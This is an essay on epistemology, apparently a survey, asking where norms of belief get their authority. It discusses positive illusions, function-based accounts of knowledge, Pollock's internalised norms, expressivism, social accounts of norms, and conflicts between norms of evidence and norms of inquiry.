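Kornblith and others who started from similar ideas concluded that beliefs have to be true to do their job properly, just as a subway map has to show the stations in the right order. Nolfi thinks there are exceptions, and the main evidence is psychological research on positive illusions, which are mildly flattering errors about oneself and one's control over events. For example, a woman might slightly overestimate her chances of succeeding in a new business. People tend to be averse to risk and afraid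 of failing, but her optimism cancels this out, so she perseveres with a project that is worth the risk. With an accurate estimate, she would have given up. Her belief guides her better because it is false, and Nolfi concludes that it may have no epistemic flaw.

This resembles the mixed system that McGrath described in arguing against Kornblith, but McGrath claimed only that such a system might serve a person's goals. Nolfi goes further and suggests that a mind producing these errors may be working as it should.

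Only some useful false beliefs meet Nolfi's standard. Nolfi imagines Bella, who will gain a great deal if she believes that 2343 is prime. It isn't (it is 3 × 781), and she has no evidence that it is. A thoroughgoing pragmatist would find nothing to criticise if she managed to believe it, but Nolfi considers the belief faulty. People aren't normally rewarded for beliefs about four-digit numbers, so a belief like this wouldn't equip them for the circumstances they usually face. The process that produced it probably also ignored the evidence, which would cause Bella trouble in most other situations.

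As Nolfi says, the evidence on positive illusions is far from conclusive. Simion discusses the same research in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, and thinks that these cases attract attention because they are exceptions and that people are for the most part extremely reliable.

Transparency also causes trouble for norms based on action. The businesswoman can't justify her estimate to herself by saying that it is too high but useful. If she wonders whether to believe it, she will ask whether it is true, and if she reasons well the useful error will disappear. These norms therefore seem able to shape such beliefs only as long as the believer doesn't consult them, and Nolfi admits that there is more to say about how they could figure in a person's own deliberation.

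Nolfi has also asked why epistemic criticism should matter to what people ought to believe all things considered. When we tell the mother that her belief goes against the footage, we assume that this bears on what she ought to believe. Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, holds that a theory should explain this conviction rather than merely accommodate it, and argues that familiar versions of two popular kinds of explanation don't fully vindicate it. One possible explanation starts from action. Nolfi (2019), in *Epistemic norms, all things considered*, argues that because our capacity for belief serves our capacity for action, what the epistemic norms recommend always bears on what believers like us have reason to believe. Papineau's John, whose false belief that he is free of cancer makes no practical difference to anyone, is a hard case for the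 claim that it always does.

### Knowledge as the function of inquiry

In *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, Simion (2025) argues that the function of inquiry is to produce knowledge, where inquiry includes even forming beliefs automatically as we walk down the street. Simion borrows an account from the philosophy of biology on which a thing's function depends on its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, this benefited our ancestors, and the benefit helps explain why there are still hearts. Likewise, inquiry produced knowledge in the past, this benefited people, and the benefit helps explain why people still inquire.

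True belief has a similar history, so Simion needs a reason to prefer knowledge. She argues that practices tend to have the most valuable goal that people can achieve. Driving is for getting you to your destination, not to a point an inch short of it, even though every completed journey passes through that point. Knowledge is more valuable than mere true belief, and it is easy to get, since people mostly need only to open their eyes or listen to others.

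Norms follow from function. A heart ought to beat at a rate that reliably pumps blood in normal conditions, and our cognitive capacities ought to work in the way that normally produces knowledge. A belief is justified if a capacity working in this way produces it. Justification doesn't require control over one's beliefs, just as a heart doesn't need control over its beating to work properly. Simion applies this to Kornblith's example of Jones, a young physicist so eager for praise that he doesn't hear a senior colleague's devastating objection to his paper. His belief in his result is unjustified because his capacities malfunctioned when they failed to take in easily available evidence.

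One might object that biological benefit doesn't settle what such norms require. Natural selection favours accuracy only where it helps survival and reproduction. An animal that takes every rustle for a predator wastes energy on false alarms but may outlive one that waits for good evidence. If its jumpiness persists because it saved the animal's ancestors, a false alarm isn't a malfunction. Humans also form beliefs by processes that don't track the truth, and these may be part of our evolved capacity for belief. The same history of benefit would fit a norm of truth, a norm of caution or a norm that permits the flattering errors Nolfi discusses.

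Simion answers that the kind of benefit determines the kind of function. Music has an aesthetic function because it gives aesthetic benefits, and any help it gives people in surviving is incidental. Similarly, knowledge is an epistemic benefit, so inquiry has an epistemic function that generates epistemic norms. This avoids the objection but assumes that knowledge is epistemically valuable, which we might have hoped the function would help explain. Simion complains that those who define justification by reliability never say why beliefs *should* come from reliable processes, but a critic could also ask her why knowledge counts as a benefit. She does illustrate the benefit in *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* with information about predators and food, but that benefit sounds biological, so by her own rule it would give our cognitive capacities a biological function.

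Simion acknowledges that a function alone does not give norms authority outside their own domain. The practices of the mafia presumably persist because they achieve what the mafia values, so they generate norms too, but these have no force outside the mafia. Epistemic norms do have force outside their own domain, because doing well epistemically is mostly good for our survival. This brings Simion closer to Kornblith than she might like. She rejects his appeal to desires, partly because people can have bad ones, but on her account too the wider authority of the norms comes from what knowledge is good for.

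### When the mechanism is faulty

Nobody's cognitive mechanisms work perfectly, and the accounts differ over what follows from this. For Shah and Velleman, a false belief is incorrect, and the mechanisms that regulate it have failed. The standard applies even to a belief influenced by wishes, like the mother's, because a belief need only be somewhat responsive to evidence. But they also say that, given the concept of belief, we may not hold someone to a standard she has no disposition to meet. If nothing could change the mother's mind, her conviction would not be a belief, and the norm would not apply to it. Helton reaches a similar result, except where love is the only obstacle.

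On Nolfi's account, a mechanism isn't faulty just because it distorts the truth. Some philosophers think that friendship requires giving a friend the benefit of the doubt, and Nolfi suggests that beliefs biased in this way may suit a human life better than neutral ones. Perhaps the mother, whose credence in her daughter's guilt should have risen to 0.79 on neutral grounds, could stop a little short of that. The account wouldn't excuse her for leaving her credence unchanged, since the partiality Nolfi defends is mild and still responds to evidence.

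Simion distinguishes failing to fulfil a function from malfunctioning. In Peter Graham's example, a surgeon removes a heart and connects it to a circuit of orange juice. The heart isn't pumping blood, but nothing is wrong with it. Similarly, if the thief on the footage was really a lookalike, a mother who believed the footage would be mistaken, though her mind was working properly. The mother who rejects it would be right by luck, and her mind would be malfunctioning.

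Simion holds that the evidence a person ought to take in is limited by what a typical human being could access and process. So Hughes does nothing wrong in suspending judgement about his unproved theorem, but the mother is not exempt just because she can't take in what most people could. On this view, a norm has to be one that people in general can follow, even if a particular person can't.

The verdict is less clear when nearly everyone shares a fault. Suppose hardly any parent could take in evidence against their own child. Simion's appeal to the typical human being suggests that this would limit what parents ought to believe, but her account of malfunction, which depends on how our capacities normally produce knowledge, suggests that almost all parents would be malfunctioning. Nolfi would ask whether this inability helped parents bring up children. Every false belief in a child's innocence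 would be incorrect by Shah and Velleman's standard, however many parents shared it.

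## Norms as internalised habits and social expectations

John Pollock, who hoped his theory would apply to artificial reasoners as well as human ones, thought that norms of belief work much like the rules for riding a bicycle. A child who is learning to ride may have to remind herself to turn the handlebars to the right when she starts falling to the right. After some practice she does it without thinking, though she can still get it wrong. On his view, norms of belief are also internalised rules, which direct a person's reasoning without her consulting them. If he is right, it is less mysterious how norms move people, because the norms are already part of how people think.

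### Reasoning by rules that nobody looks up

One of Pollock's norms of belief is that if something looks red to you, and you have no reason to think that it isn't, you may believe that it is red. People follow this norm without reciting it. Pollock contrasted reasoning with life in the navy, where people do things by the book. In *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*, Alvin Plantinga notes that norms for cycling are about what a cyclist ought to do, whereas norms of belief are only about what one may believe. He adds that a cyclist usually starts by following her norms consciously, whereas most norms of belief are internalised from the start.

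Pollock argued that a norm can direct reasoning only if it refers to the reasoner's own internal states, such as her beliefs or the way things look to her. This rules out "Use reliable methods" as a guide, because a person can respond to her belief that a method is reliable but not directly to whether it is. Pollock concluded that theories that define justification in terms of reliability must be about something else, presumably knowledge.

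Much of what people believe doesn't come from reasoning. In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock distinguishes reasoning, which is slow because it goes step by step, from "quick and inflexible" modules. When someone catches a baseball, a module estimates its path almost at once, but only by assuming that nothing will get in the ball's way. If the ball is going to bounce off a telephone pole, the catcher has to wait for the bounce before he can tell where it will land. Pollock thought that such modules also do most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference.

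People use reasoning in situations for which they have no module, and to monitor their modules and override them when necessary. They accept what a module delivers unless they have an explicit reason not to. They can observe only the belief a module produces, not how it works, so Pollock held that norms of rationality don't apply to its workings. Those norms do apply to what people do with the belief, and people should let reasoning settle what they believe if there is time. A module may make the mother sure of her daughter's innocence as soon as she hears the accusation. Pollock would not consider that irrational, but he would consider her irrational if she let this first reaction stand after watching the footage and having time to think about it.

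People can therefore break norms they have internalised, which Pollock found puzzling. If we were designing a reasoner, he asked, wouldn't it be better to make wishful thinking impossible, by turning the norms into laws the reasoner couldn't violate? He suspected there might be a good reason humans aren't like that, but admitted he didn't know what it was.

### Whether the norms people have can be wrong

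An obvious objection is that Pollock describes the norms people have, not the ones they should have. A cyclist, for example, can internalise bad habits.

Pollock's reply depends on a theory of concepts. He thought a concept's role in reasoning makes it the concept it is. That role consists of what counts as a reason for applying the concept and what we may conclude once we have applied it. The norm about things that look red is then part of having the concept of red. Anyone who reasoned by a different norm would be using a different concept, so their norm couldn't conflict with ours. It follows that the norms people actually have must be correct, and that a belief is justified if the believer holds it in accordance with her own norms.

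Plantinga objects with the case of Paul, who has a brain lesion. Whenever Paul hears something that sounds like a church bell, he believes that whatever is making the sound is orange. His norms now permit this belief, and on one occasion it happens to be true. Pollock also required, roughly, that someone who knows something would still be justified in believing it whatever further truths he learned. But Paul's norms might well go on permitting his belief whatever he learned, and he is still nowhere near knowing that the thing is orange.

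Pollock's theory implies that Paul no longer has our concept of orange. That may be right, but something has plainly gone wrong with Paul, and it is hard to see how Pollock could explain what, since Paul reasons correctly by the norms he now has. Similarly, Pollock can explain why the norms of Stich's imagined foreign culture don't conflict with ours, but not why anyone should prefer to reason with our concepts rather than theirs.

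He also needs to distinguish having an unusual norm from breaking a common one. If the mother always discounts evidence against her daughter, we might say this is her norm, in which case her belief is justified. Pollock would presumably say that she is breaking a norm she shares with everyone else, as he does about wishful thinking. One sign of this would be her criticising another parent for reasoning the same way. But if she accepts the norm enough to apply it to other people, we might expect it to have some effect on her own belief.

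### From judging a belief unjustified to giving it up

Someone who judges that she ought to give to charity is usually at least somewhat motivated to do so, and many moral philosophers think that this motivation is part of making a moral judgement. Boult and Köhler (2020), in *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation*, ask whether the same is true of judgements about what one ought to believe. They note Allan Hazlett's argument that such judgements aren't really normative because they don't necessarily motivate anyone.

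Any such link requires the judgement to motivate something. Klemens Kappel and Emil Moeller suggest that judging that someone knows something motivates an action, which is to stop inquiring into it. They argue that merely believing it doesn't have this effect, since someone who believes that the bank will be open on Saturday may still check if a lot depends on it. Boult and Köhler reply that when the stakes are high, people sometimes keep checking things they know, too. Their simpler explanation of why people usually stop is that knowledge is a goal of inquiry, and people tend to lose interest in a goal once they think they have reached it.

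Veli Mitova suggests instead that the judgement motivates belief itself. But desires and intentions motivate people by getting them to do what they intend, and most philosophers deny that anyone can form a belief just by intending to. Mitova answers that belief is no less voluntary than action, since people believe and act for reasons. However, a belief can respond to reasons without carrying out an intention to believe, so responding to reasons isn't the kind of motivation she needs.

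Boult and Köhler think the most promising view is a third one, which they adapt from Bob Beddor and call dispositional internalism. On this view, anyone who judges that she ought to believe something is thereby at least somewhat disposed to believe it, and she needn't intend anything. A scientist might say, "I wish the results had been different, but the evidence supports this", and find that she now believes it. People don't often make such judgements explicitly, but background judgements about what counts as evidence may influence what they believe when they simply look around.

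They admit, however, that this restates the link more than it explains it. A person may be disposed to shake with fear when something reminds her of a trauma, but a judgement isn't supposed to lead to a belief in that way. Plans might serve as a model. A plan to go to Paris regulates a person's intentions, so perhaps a judgement about evidence regulates her beliefs in a similar way. But if the judgement works just as plans do, we are back with Mitova's view and its problem about believing at will. If it works differently, we still need an account of how it works.

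### Believing against one's own judgement

Suppose that the mother now admits that her belief is unjustified. "I know I ought to think she did it," she tells her sister, "but I don't." We can easily imagine someone saying this sincerely, but nobody could if such a judgement always changed the belief. She is much like Shah and Velleman's traveller, who concludes that the plane won't crash but still believes that it will.

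This is a problem for the claim that the judgement always succeeds, but not for dispositional internalism. The mother need only have some tendency to change her mind, which her love for her daughter may outweigh. Boult and Köhler also expect any such link to hold only with qualifications, for example for psychologically normal people.

With enough qualifications, though, it would be difficult to find a counterexample to the view. Whenever a judgement had no effect, defenders of the view could say that something had blocked the disposition or that the person wasn't normal. The view would be more convincing if the judgement usually had some other effect on people like the mother. For example, she might stop vouching for her daughter to the neighbours, or have doubts when the girl is away for a week. If it had no such effect, I would suspect that she was only repeating what she knows other people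 think.

The link also seems to hold only for judgements about one's own beliefs. The daughter's friends, who haven't seen the footage, may reasonably think she is innocent. The shop owner can agree that their belief is reasonable without feeling any inclination to share it.

### What such a judgement could be a desire for

Some philosophers, known as epistemic expressivists, would explain the link by saying that these judgements are partly or wholly like desires. According to Allan Gibbard, someone who says "Mary knows that it's raining" expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgement about the rain. Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023), in *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*, argue that this creates a problem, because desire-like states motivate people and expressivists have to explain what these judgements motivate people to do. Believing and ending an inquiry are no better as answers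 for expressivists than they were for Mitova, or for Kappel and Moeller.

Perhaps judging a belief justified motivates people to adopt good habits. But people can't adopt habits of forming beliefs, such as trusting reliable sources, at will, just as they can't adopt beliefs at will. Habits of inquiry are easier to control, but people often judge a belief justified without knowing which habits led to it. Many would say that the immunologist Anthony Fauci was justified in his beliefs about how Covid-19 kills, though they have little idea how he reads a paper or checks a dataset.

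Gibbard also mentions a feeling of "Oops". For example, Michael thinks that he ought to believe what most life scientists say about Covid-19 vaccines. He learns that they think a certain vaccine is safe, notices that he doesn't believe it, and feels that he has made a mistake. But a bare feeling of having made a mistake can't explain why he then comes to believe that this vaccine is safe, rather than forming some unrelated belief. If the feeling includes the information that his mistake is about this vaccine, it looks like a belief.

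Duval and Côté-Bouchard point out that anyone who takes epistemic judgements to be ordinary beliefs has an easier explanation. A person who believes that it is cold and wet will normally infer that it is wet. Similarly, a person who believes that she ought to believe something will, in the right conditions, infer that it is true. The second inference is looser, which fits the mother's case well. "It's cold and wet, but it isn't wet" is a contradiction, whereas "I ought to believe she stole, but she didn't" could be true, since evidence can mislead.

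Duval and Côté-Bouchard think the expressivists' best reply is that epistemic judgements motivate people to criticise and praise what others say, as people in a wide variety of cultures do. But a general desire to speak up when others contradict us might explain this behaviour just as well. If Michael's argument assumes that the morning was dry, Julie may object simply because she remembers the rain. Duval and Côté-Bouchard don't decide whether expressivists can answer this objection.

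However, a desire to contradict people doesn't explain all such criticism. If the mother decided in a temper that her daughter was a thief, the shop owner would agree with her conclusion but might still tell her that a row is no basis for it. This suggests that people care how others form their beliefs, even beliefs they share. It doesn't rescue expressivism, since the shop owner may simply believe that her grounds are bad and want to say so.

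### Norms that make testimony trustworthy

One reason to care how others form their beliefs is that people depend on what others tell them. Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, use this dependence to explain where norms of belief come from. People need true beliefs to get most of what they want, and nobody can find out enough alone. But relying on others is risky, because the truth may be hard to discover and wishful thinking is tempting. Shared rules reduce the risk. As Sinan Dogramaci argues, if you and I draw conclusions in the same way, I can accept yours without going through your evidence. Without shared rules, people could rely only on the few who seemed to reason as they did.

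David Henderson, whose work this account draws on, stresses that people learn from each other how to inquire as well as what is true. On this view, the norms are expectations that members of a community share, and members have a motive to meet them because they all contribute to and rely on a common stock of beliefs.

Communities also enforce these norms. Parents and teachers correct children, and adults call each other irrational or stop trusting what they say. In time people internalise the norms and follow them even when it doesn't suit them. Bernard Williams thought people had to value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake if they were to share information reliably, and Hannon and Woodard say something similar about norms of belief. These norms may work best when people don't think of them as useful. On this account, people acquire Pollock's internalised rules from others, although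 he thought people mostly have them from the start.

It also suggests an answer to Kelly's objection that evidence binds people whatever their goals. Alexei has very good evidence that his wife is having an affair. If he believes it, he won't be able to hide his coldness and the marriage will end, so believing that she is faithful would serve his goals better. But on this account the norm exists so that people can trust each other's word, rather than for Alexei's benefit in particular, and it would serve that purpose badly if anyone with something to gain were exempt.

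The account also applies to people who can't comply. If the mother's neighbours hear that she dismissed the footage, they may stop relying on what she says about her daughter. That protects them whether or not it changes her mind. They may do this and still excuse her, since Hannon and Woodard allow that not every violation deserves criticism.

### Rules that belong to a practice

Communities can enforce bad norms. A sect might punish anyone who doubted its leader, and its members would then share beliefs that were mostly false. Fleisher addresses this problem in *Epistemic Practices*. He thinks that norms of belief are the internal rules of social practices that aim at things like truth, knowledge and understanding, but only if those practices promote these aims reliably enough. A practice may fail this test if other rules would do much better and its members are in a position to know it.

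More than one set of rules may be acceptable, and a community then chooses among them by convention. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a rule allowing people to infer the theorem from those axioms in one step would never lead to error. We still don't allow it, because other people couldn't follow the inference, and a community needs steps that everyone can take and trust.

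Fleisher also separates the reason for having a practice from the reasons that count within it, as John Rawls did with promising. Promising is useful, but someone who promised to repay you can't keep that promise by giving the money to a better cause. Similarly, we have epistemic practices because they help us reach the truth, but their rules may forbid believing something for the sake of reaching more truths later. On this view, the angel's offer gives nobody an epistemic reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, just as a bribe to bowl badly doesn't make a gutter ball a good throw.

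### The unwilling member

Suppose you join a bowling league only to please a friend, and don't care how you play. Fleisher points out that other players can still judge your throws by the rules of bowling. In the same way, people can judge the beliefs of someone who doesn't care about truth. But you can ignore the rules of bowling if you have no reason to bowl well, and you can leave the league. It isn't obvious that someone who doesn't care about truth has any more reason to follow the evidence than you have to follow those rules.

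*Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) critically examines whether collective goals can explain the unconditional authority that norms of belief seem to have. The difficulty is clearest for Michelle Dyke's view that a community's goals give its members reasons to believe. A village may want very much to win a prize for its gardens, but it doesn't follow that a resident who dislikes gardening has a reason to plant roses. Fleisher also thinks that those who appeal to social goals still have to explain why these goals bind individuals.

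Hannon and Woodard avoid the difficulty by claiming less. They distinguish norms that apply to people whatever they want from norms that also give people a reason to comply whatever they want. They argue that norms of belief are only of the first kind, so there could be someone who ought to follow the evidence but has no reason to. They think such people would be extremely rare, because careless believers usually harm their own projects, pick up bad habits and lose other people's trust. We could still criticise someone who had no reason to follow the evidence, as we can criticise a man who is cruel to his wife even if nothing he cares about gives him a reason to stop. Telling such a person that he has a reason might do some good, even if it were false.

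Their position is consistent, but it gives up much of what Kelly wanted to explain. He thought that the evidence itself gives a person a strong reason to believe, whereas on this account it may give her none. The norms then become much like etiquette, although most people who ignore them have far more at stake. Fleisher similarly allows that it can be perfectly reasonable not to care about epistemic norms.

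Social pressure may also change what people say more easily than what they believe. The mother has a good reason to want her neighbours' trust, and she could win some of it back by telling them she now thinks her daughter did it. She can decide to say that whether or not she believes it.

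## Norms for inquiry and for the upkeep of beliefs

Besides choosing her words, the mother can ask the shop for the rest of the recording, find out where her daughter was that afternoon, or look in the girl's room. She can do all of this without believing anything at will. Some philosophers therefore think that norms for people with limited control over their beliefs should start with what those people do, such as where they look, how carefully they check and when they stop.

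### Wanting the truth

Kornblith defended a view of this kind in 1983, ten years before he traced norms of belief to desires. A responsible believer, he wrote, wants true beliefs and acts on that desire. A belief is justified if it is "the product of epistemically responsible action", meaning action such a person might have taken. Jones, the physicist who didn't hear his colleague's objection, may reason well from the evidence he took in. His fault is that he wasn't listening, and someone who wanted the truth about his result would have listened.

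James Montmarquet put more weight on the motive, the desire to reach the truth and avoid error, which he called conscientiousness. Fanatics can have this desire too, so he added traits that would keep it in check, such as openness to other people's ideas and the courage to hold an unpopular one. In his view, these traits don't need a good record of producing true beliefs to count as virtues. He thought laziness still wouldn't be a virtue if a demon had arranged the world so that lazy thinkers found more truths than careful ones.

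Linda Zagzebski also makes the motivation for knowledge part of intellectual virtue, but she requires success too. On her account, a person is open-minded only if she has the right motive and reliably achieves its aim. Knowledge has to come from acts of intellectual virtue. Justification requires less. Roughly, a belief is justified if someone with virtuous motives, and a virtuous person's understanding of her situation, might hold it.

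These accounts differ over a well-motivated person who lives in misleading surroundings. Simion describes a doctor in a remote village, with no internet access, who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers. The literature he read years ago supported this, and colleagues who have always been reliable tell him that nothing has changed. Newer studies, however, have found that a bacterium is the cause. Suppose he also badly wants to get it right. Kornblith can count his belief as justified, since a responsible person in that village might have done the same. Montmarquet can add that the doctor is no less virtuous than a luckier colleague. Zagzebski can agree that the belief is justified, though a false belief can't be knowledge. But if the doctor's surroundings misled him about nearly everything, he would lack the reliable success that virtue requires on her account, however hard he tried.

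Greco (1990), in *Internalism and epistemically responsible belief*, discusses the intuition that two people with the same beliefs and experiences are equally justified. This intuition favours Montmarquet, because a twin of the village doctor in a world where stress did cause ulcers would have done nothing better. Patients would still be better off with the twin. Katzav (1998), in *Riggs on Strong Justification*, reports Wayne Riggs's view that responsibility and likely truth are separate requirements on belief and can conflict. That seems the right way to treat the doctor, since we can expect people to search honestly but not to be lucky in their informants.

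Simion thinks that responsibility is the wrong test of justification. She contrasts the village doctor with one in a big city who holds the same belief, could easily find the new studies, and doesn't care enough to look. The city doctor's belief is unjustified. Kornblith would agree and point to his indifference, but Simion attributes the difference between the doctors to their evidence, because the city doctor is in a position to know that he should read up on the subject. She also argues that good intellectual character allows for lapses. A normally careful physicist might once fail to take in an objection, and his belief would then be as unjustified as Jones's.

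Kornblith could reply that he is assessing what the physicist did on that occasion, not the physicist's character. If the physicist was daydreaming, he wasn't acting on a desire for the truth. The reply doesn't cover a physicist who listens as hard as he can and still fails to take in an objection that most people in his field would have grasped. On Kornblith's account, this physicist's belief seems to be justified, whereas Simion can say that the physicist's mind malfunctioned.

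### Looking after the beliefs one has

Most beliefs don't come from an inquiry. Chrisman (2020) points out in *Believing as We Ought and the Democratic Route to Knowledge* that hardly anyone has weighed up reasons for believing that Mexico's currency is the peso. He has also used the example of his belief that his parents were born in eastern Kentucky. He has no idea when or how he formed it, and he has since gained a great deal of evidence and forgotten a great deal. Whether he ought to believe it now can't depend much on how well he formed it.

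Chrisman argues against Sosa, who compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate, skilful, and accurate because it was skilful. Chrisman thinks a belief is a state, so it can't be a performance. Forming a belief is more like a shot, but it is usually over quickly, and people hold the resulting belief for years. During that time they check their beliefs, keep some, drop others, and notice that one supports or conflicts with another. Chrisman thinks our agency over belief lies largely in maintaining a system of beliefs in this way. He compares it to maintaining a marriage or sticking to a healthy diet, which people can do well or badly but never finish.

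If he is right, norms of belief apply to people partly through norms about upkeep, just as somebody ought to make sure a clock strikes if it ought to strike. Norms about upkeep would require actions. For example, someone who learns that a friend is a liar should reconsider whatever they believe only on that friend's word. Someone with two conflicting beliefs should re-examine both instead of dropping the one they like less. But people shouldn't recheck everything so often that they never learn anything new. Suppose the mother once blamed a lodger for missing money because she was sure her daughter hadn't taken it. Even if she can't yet believe that her daughter stole from the shop, she can go back over what happened with the lodger.

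Upkeep norms seem to depend on other norms, however. Just as nobody can look after a garden without some idea of what a garden in good order is like, it is hard to say what maintaining beliefs well involves without already having views about evidence and consistency. Norms of upkeep may govern what people should do about the standards for belief, but they can't replace those standards. Chrisman has since come to think that focusing on individual believers leaves something out. He now starts from the ways communities manage information, and argues that individuals owe some of their intellectual autonomy to them.

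### Counting windows

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) argues that zetetic norms, or norms of inquiry, regularly conflict with the familiar norms of belief. In her example, someone in the window business needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so they stand outside Grand Central Station and count for an hour.

She could learn a huge amount during that hour, but if she tried to learn much of it, she would lose count. She could watch the people going past, or work out what time it is in Shanghai or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. If a man walks by with a dog, she could conclude that he isn't walking a polar bear or a peacock.

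Suppose that halfway up the building she becomes aware that two people beside her are discussing the sale of their house. Then:

1. Anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it. Friedman calls this the zetetic instrumental principle.
2. Concentrating on the windows is a necessary means to finishing the count, so she ought to concentrate.
3. She can't concentrate and also follow the conversation. If she ought to do one thing, and doing another would prevent it, she may not do the other. So she may not form beliefs about the house.
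4. However, she can hear every word, and people may always believe what they have excellent evidence for. So she may form beliefs about the house.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. The fourth relies on a very weak norm that only permits belief, and Friedman knows of no epistemologist who explicitly rejects it. If evidence *requires* belief, the counter cannot avoid breaking one of the two norms. We could treat believing everything one's evidence supports as an ideal rather than a requirement. Someone who forgot about the windows and learned all she could about the street would then come closer to the ideal than someone who finished the count. A creature with enough attention could do both, so the conflict arises from the limits of human minds.

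The obvious reply is that the principle about means is practical and has nothing to do with epistemology. Friedman answers that the principle concerns how people get from ignorance to knowledge, and she finds it arbitrary for epistemologists to study only the moment when a belief forms. In another paper, she describes wondering on a walk what the letters "S.S." stood for. Epistemologists rarely ask questions such as whether she should have started investigating at once or finished the walk first, and whether she had to use the best method or could have used a worse one.

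Friedman would rather give up the blanket permission to follow one's evidence, but that creates a problem. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you listen to the next table instead and learn that someone there had twenty-eight guests for Thanksgiving. You now know this, so your belief is presumably justified. But if a belief is justified only when you were permitted to form it, then you were permitted to eavesdrop after all. Friedman therefore has to deny either that knowledge requires justification or that justification requires permission.

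### Two objects to judge

Kahn, in *Essays on ideal norms and non-ideal agents*, argues that we should reject a principle very close to the third step, and that Friedman's conflict then disappears. According to this principle, if you ought to come to believe one thing and can't come to believe a second at the same time, you may not come to believe the second. There is also independent reason to doubt it, because people's evidence always supports more conclusions than they can draw at once. If evidence requires belief, the principle would make norms of belief conflict even when nobody was inquiring into anything. The corresponding principle for actions is harder to reject, since if you ought to be in class at nine, you surely may not be in bed then.

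Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, keeps both norms but applies them to different things. Suppose Holmes is interviewing a witness to a murder and becomes distracted by a bird flying strangely outside the window. If he watched it, he would be inquiring badly, but his resulting beliefs about the bird could still be rational. Thorstad finds the same split in practical life. A lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers in a riptide and at once decides to save the nearest. She could have seen that another swimmer was in more danger, so she ought to have chosen that one. But she was right to decide quickly, since a slower method would have done more harm than good. These judgements are consistent because the first is about what she decided and the second is about how she decided it.

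Thorstad adds that defenders of norms of evidence meant them this way. Richard Feldman, for instance, wrote that his theory "doesn't address questions of how to conduct inquiry over periods of time". Fleisher also thinks the tension is only apparent, and he takes both sorts of norm to be rules of the same kind of social practice.

Friedman's fourth step is about forming a belief, which seems to be part of an inquiry, so Thorstad has to say that norms of evidence apply only to having a belief. The window counter may then be permitted to have beliefs about the house that she isn't permitted to stop and form. This is fairly ordinary, though Friedman considers the possibility and finds it uncomfortable. Similarly, a woman who has promised to look after a child this afternoon may be permitted to own a certain painting, but not to go out and buy it then.

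### When time and attention run short

In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) builds on Herbert Simon's idea that theories of limited agents should focus less on which attitudes to have and more on how to arrive at them. Thorstad thinks that people ought to inquire in whatever way is best, given their information, and that they inquire rationally when they do so for the reasons that make it best. What is best depends on knowledge and accuracy, but also on time, effort and everything else of value. He therefore sees no need for special epistemic norms of inquiry. For example, when we tell someone not to look into a conspiracy theory, we usually give the practical reason that it would be a waste of time.

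Some apparent mistakes look sensible once we consider the effort needed to avoid them. For example, people often estimate a quantity by starting from some number and adjusting it step by step, and they tend to stop too soon. But every adjustment takes effort, so stopping early may be worth the loss of accuracy.

In a Syndicate symposium on the book, Alexandra Peláez objects that even a pointless investigation of a conspiracy theory can go well or badly. Whether the investigator uses reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence doesn't depend on whether she should have started. Thorstad replies that an activity can have internal standards that aren't epistemic. For example, choosing a breakfast cereal has standards of relevance too, but philosophers don't usually regard norms for choosing as epistemic. He can also accept that some inquiries are better than others *as inquiries*, because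 that doesn't yet settle how anyone ought to inquire.

Z Quanbeck argues that the view is far too demanding. If only the best inquiry is rational, people who read celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to do the most good are irrational, however sensibly they go about it. Most inquirers would then be irrational, although Thorstad set out to defend them. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be rational as a way of getting at the truth even if it wasn't worth doing. Thorstad answers that a purely epistemic standard could demand even more. It might require everyone to read philosophy while brushing their teeth, as Derek Parfit did. Thorstad also says that it is often easy to find a good option even when it is hard to find the best one. But if only the best inquiry is rational, finding a good option doesn't make the people he defends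 rational unless rationality comes in degrees, a possibility he mentions.

Begby (2024), in *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems*, goes further and argues that the justification of beliefs depends on how people divide their effort between inquiries. He opposes the common view that a belief must fit the evidence available to a person, whether or not she has collected it. Simion defends roughly this duty in *Resistance to Evidence*. Begby's best example is the 1919 eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would deflect starlight by 1.74 arc seconds, about twice the Newtonian figure, and Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson sent equipment to Principe and Brazil to test this. The results favoured Einstein, but several cameras were out of focus and some results were closer to Newton's figure. Eddington and Dyson knew that they could try again at a later eclipse, and that the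 new results might count against the theory. They decided that another attempt wasn't worth it, and Begby thinks they were justified both in that decision and in believing the theory.

Begby argues that effort spent on one question is taken from others. If neglecting available evidence always threatened justification, people could never improve their position on one question without endangering it on several more. He proposes that they inquire wherever they can expect to learn the most, which depends on how likely they are to find the evidence and how much it would change their beliefs across all their questions. He offers no formula, but a simple one would compare the expected number of changed beliefs. Suppose an archaeologist has a 0.9 chance of confirming the site of a Roman camp, which would change one of her other beliefs, and a 0.3 chance of finding an inscription that would change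 ten. The expected number of changes is 0.9 for the camp and 3 for the inscription, so she should look for the inscription.

One result is that two research groups could put the same effort into a question, yet only one would be justified in its answer because the other had neglected something more important. That neglect is a reasonable basis for judging how well the groups managed their time, but a much stranger one for judging whether their answers are justified, especially if they have the same evidence.

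### Whether these are only practical norms

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that the attitude a person is justified in having is the one that fits her evidence. On their view, how she got the evidence and whether she should have looked for more are separate matters. The norms in this section may therefore be practical norms about what to do, with no bearing on what she ought to believe now.

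Feldman and Conee can criticise the city doctor's belief even though he has read only the old studies. He also knows that medicine changes and that he hasn't checked for years, and this evidence should already make him less sure. Only his failure to look for newer studies falls outside their theory, and we can criticise that separately.

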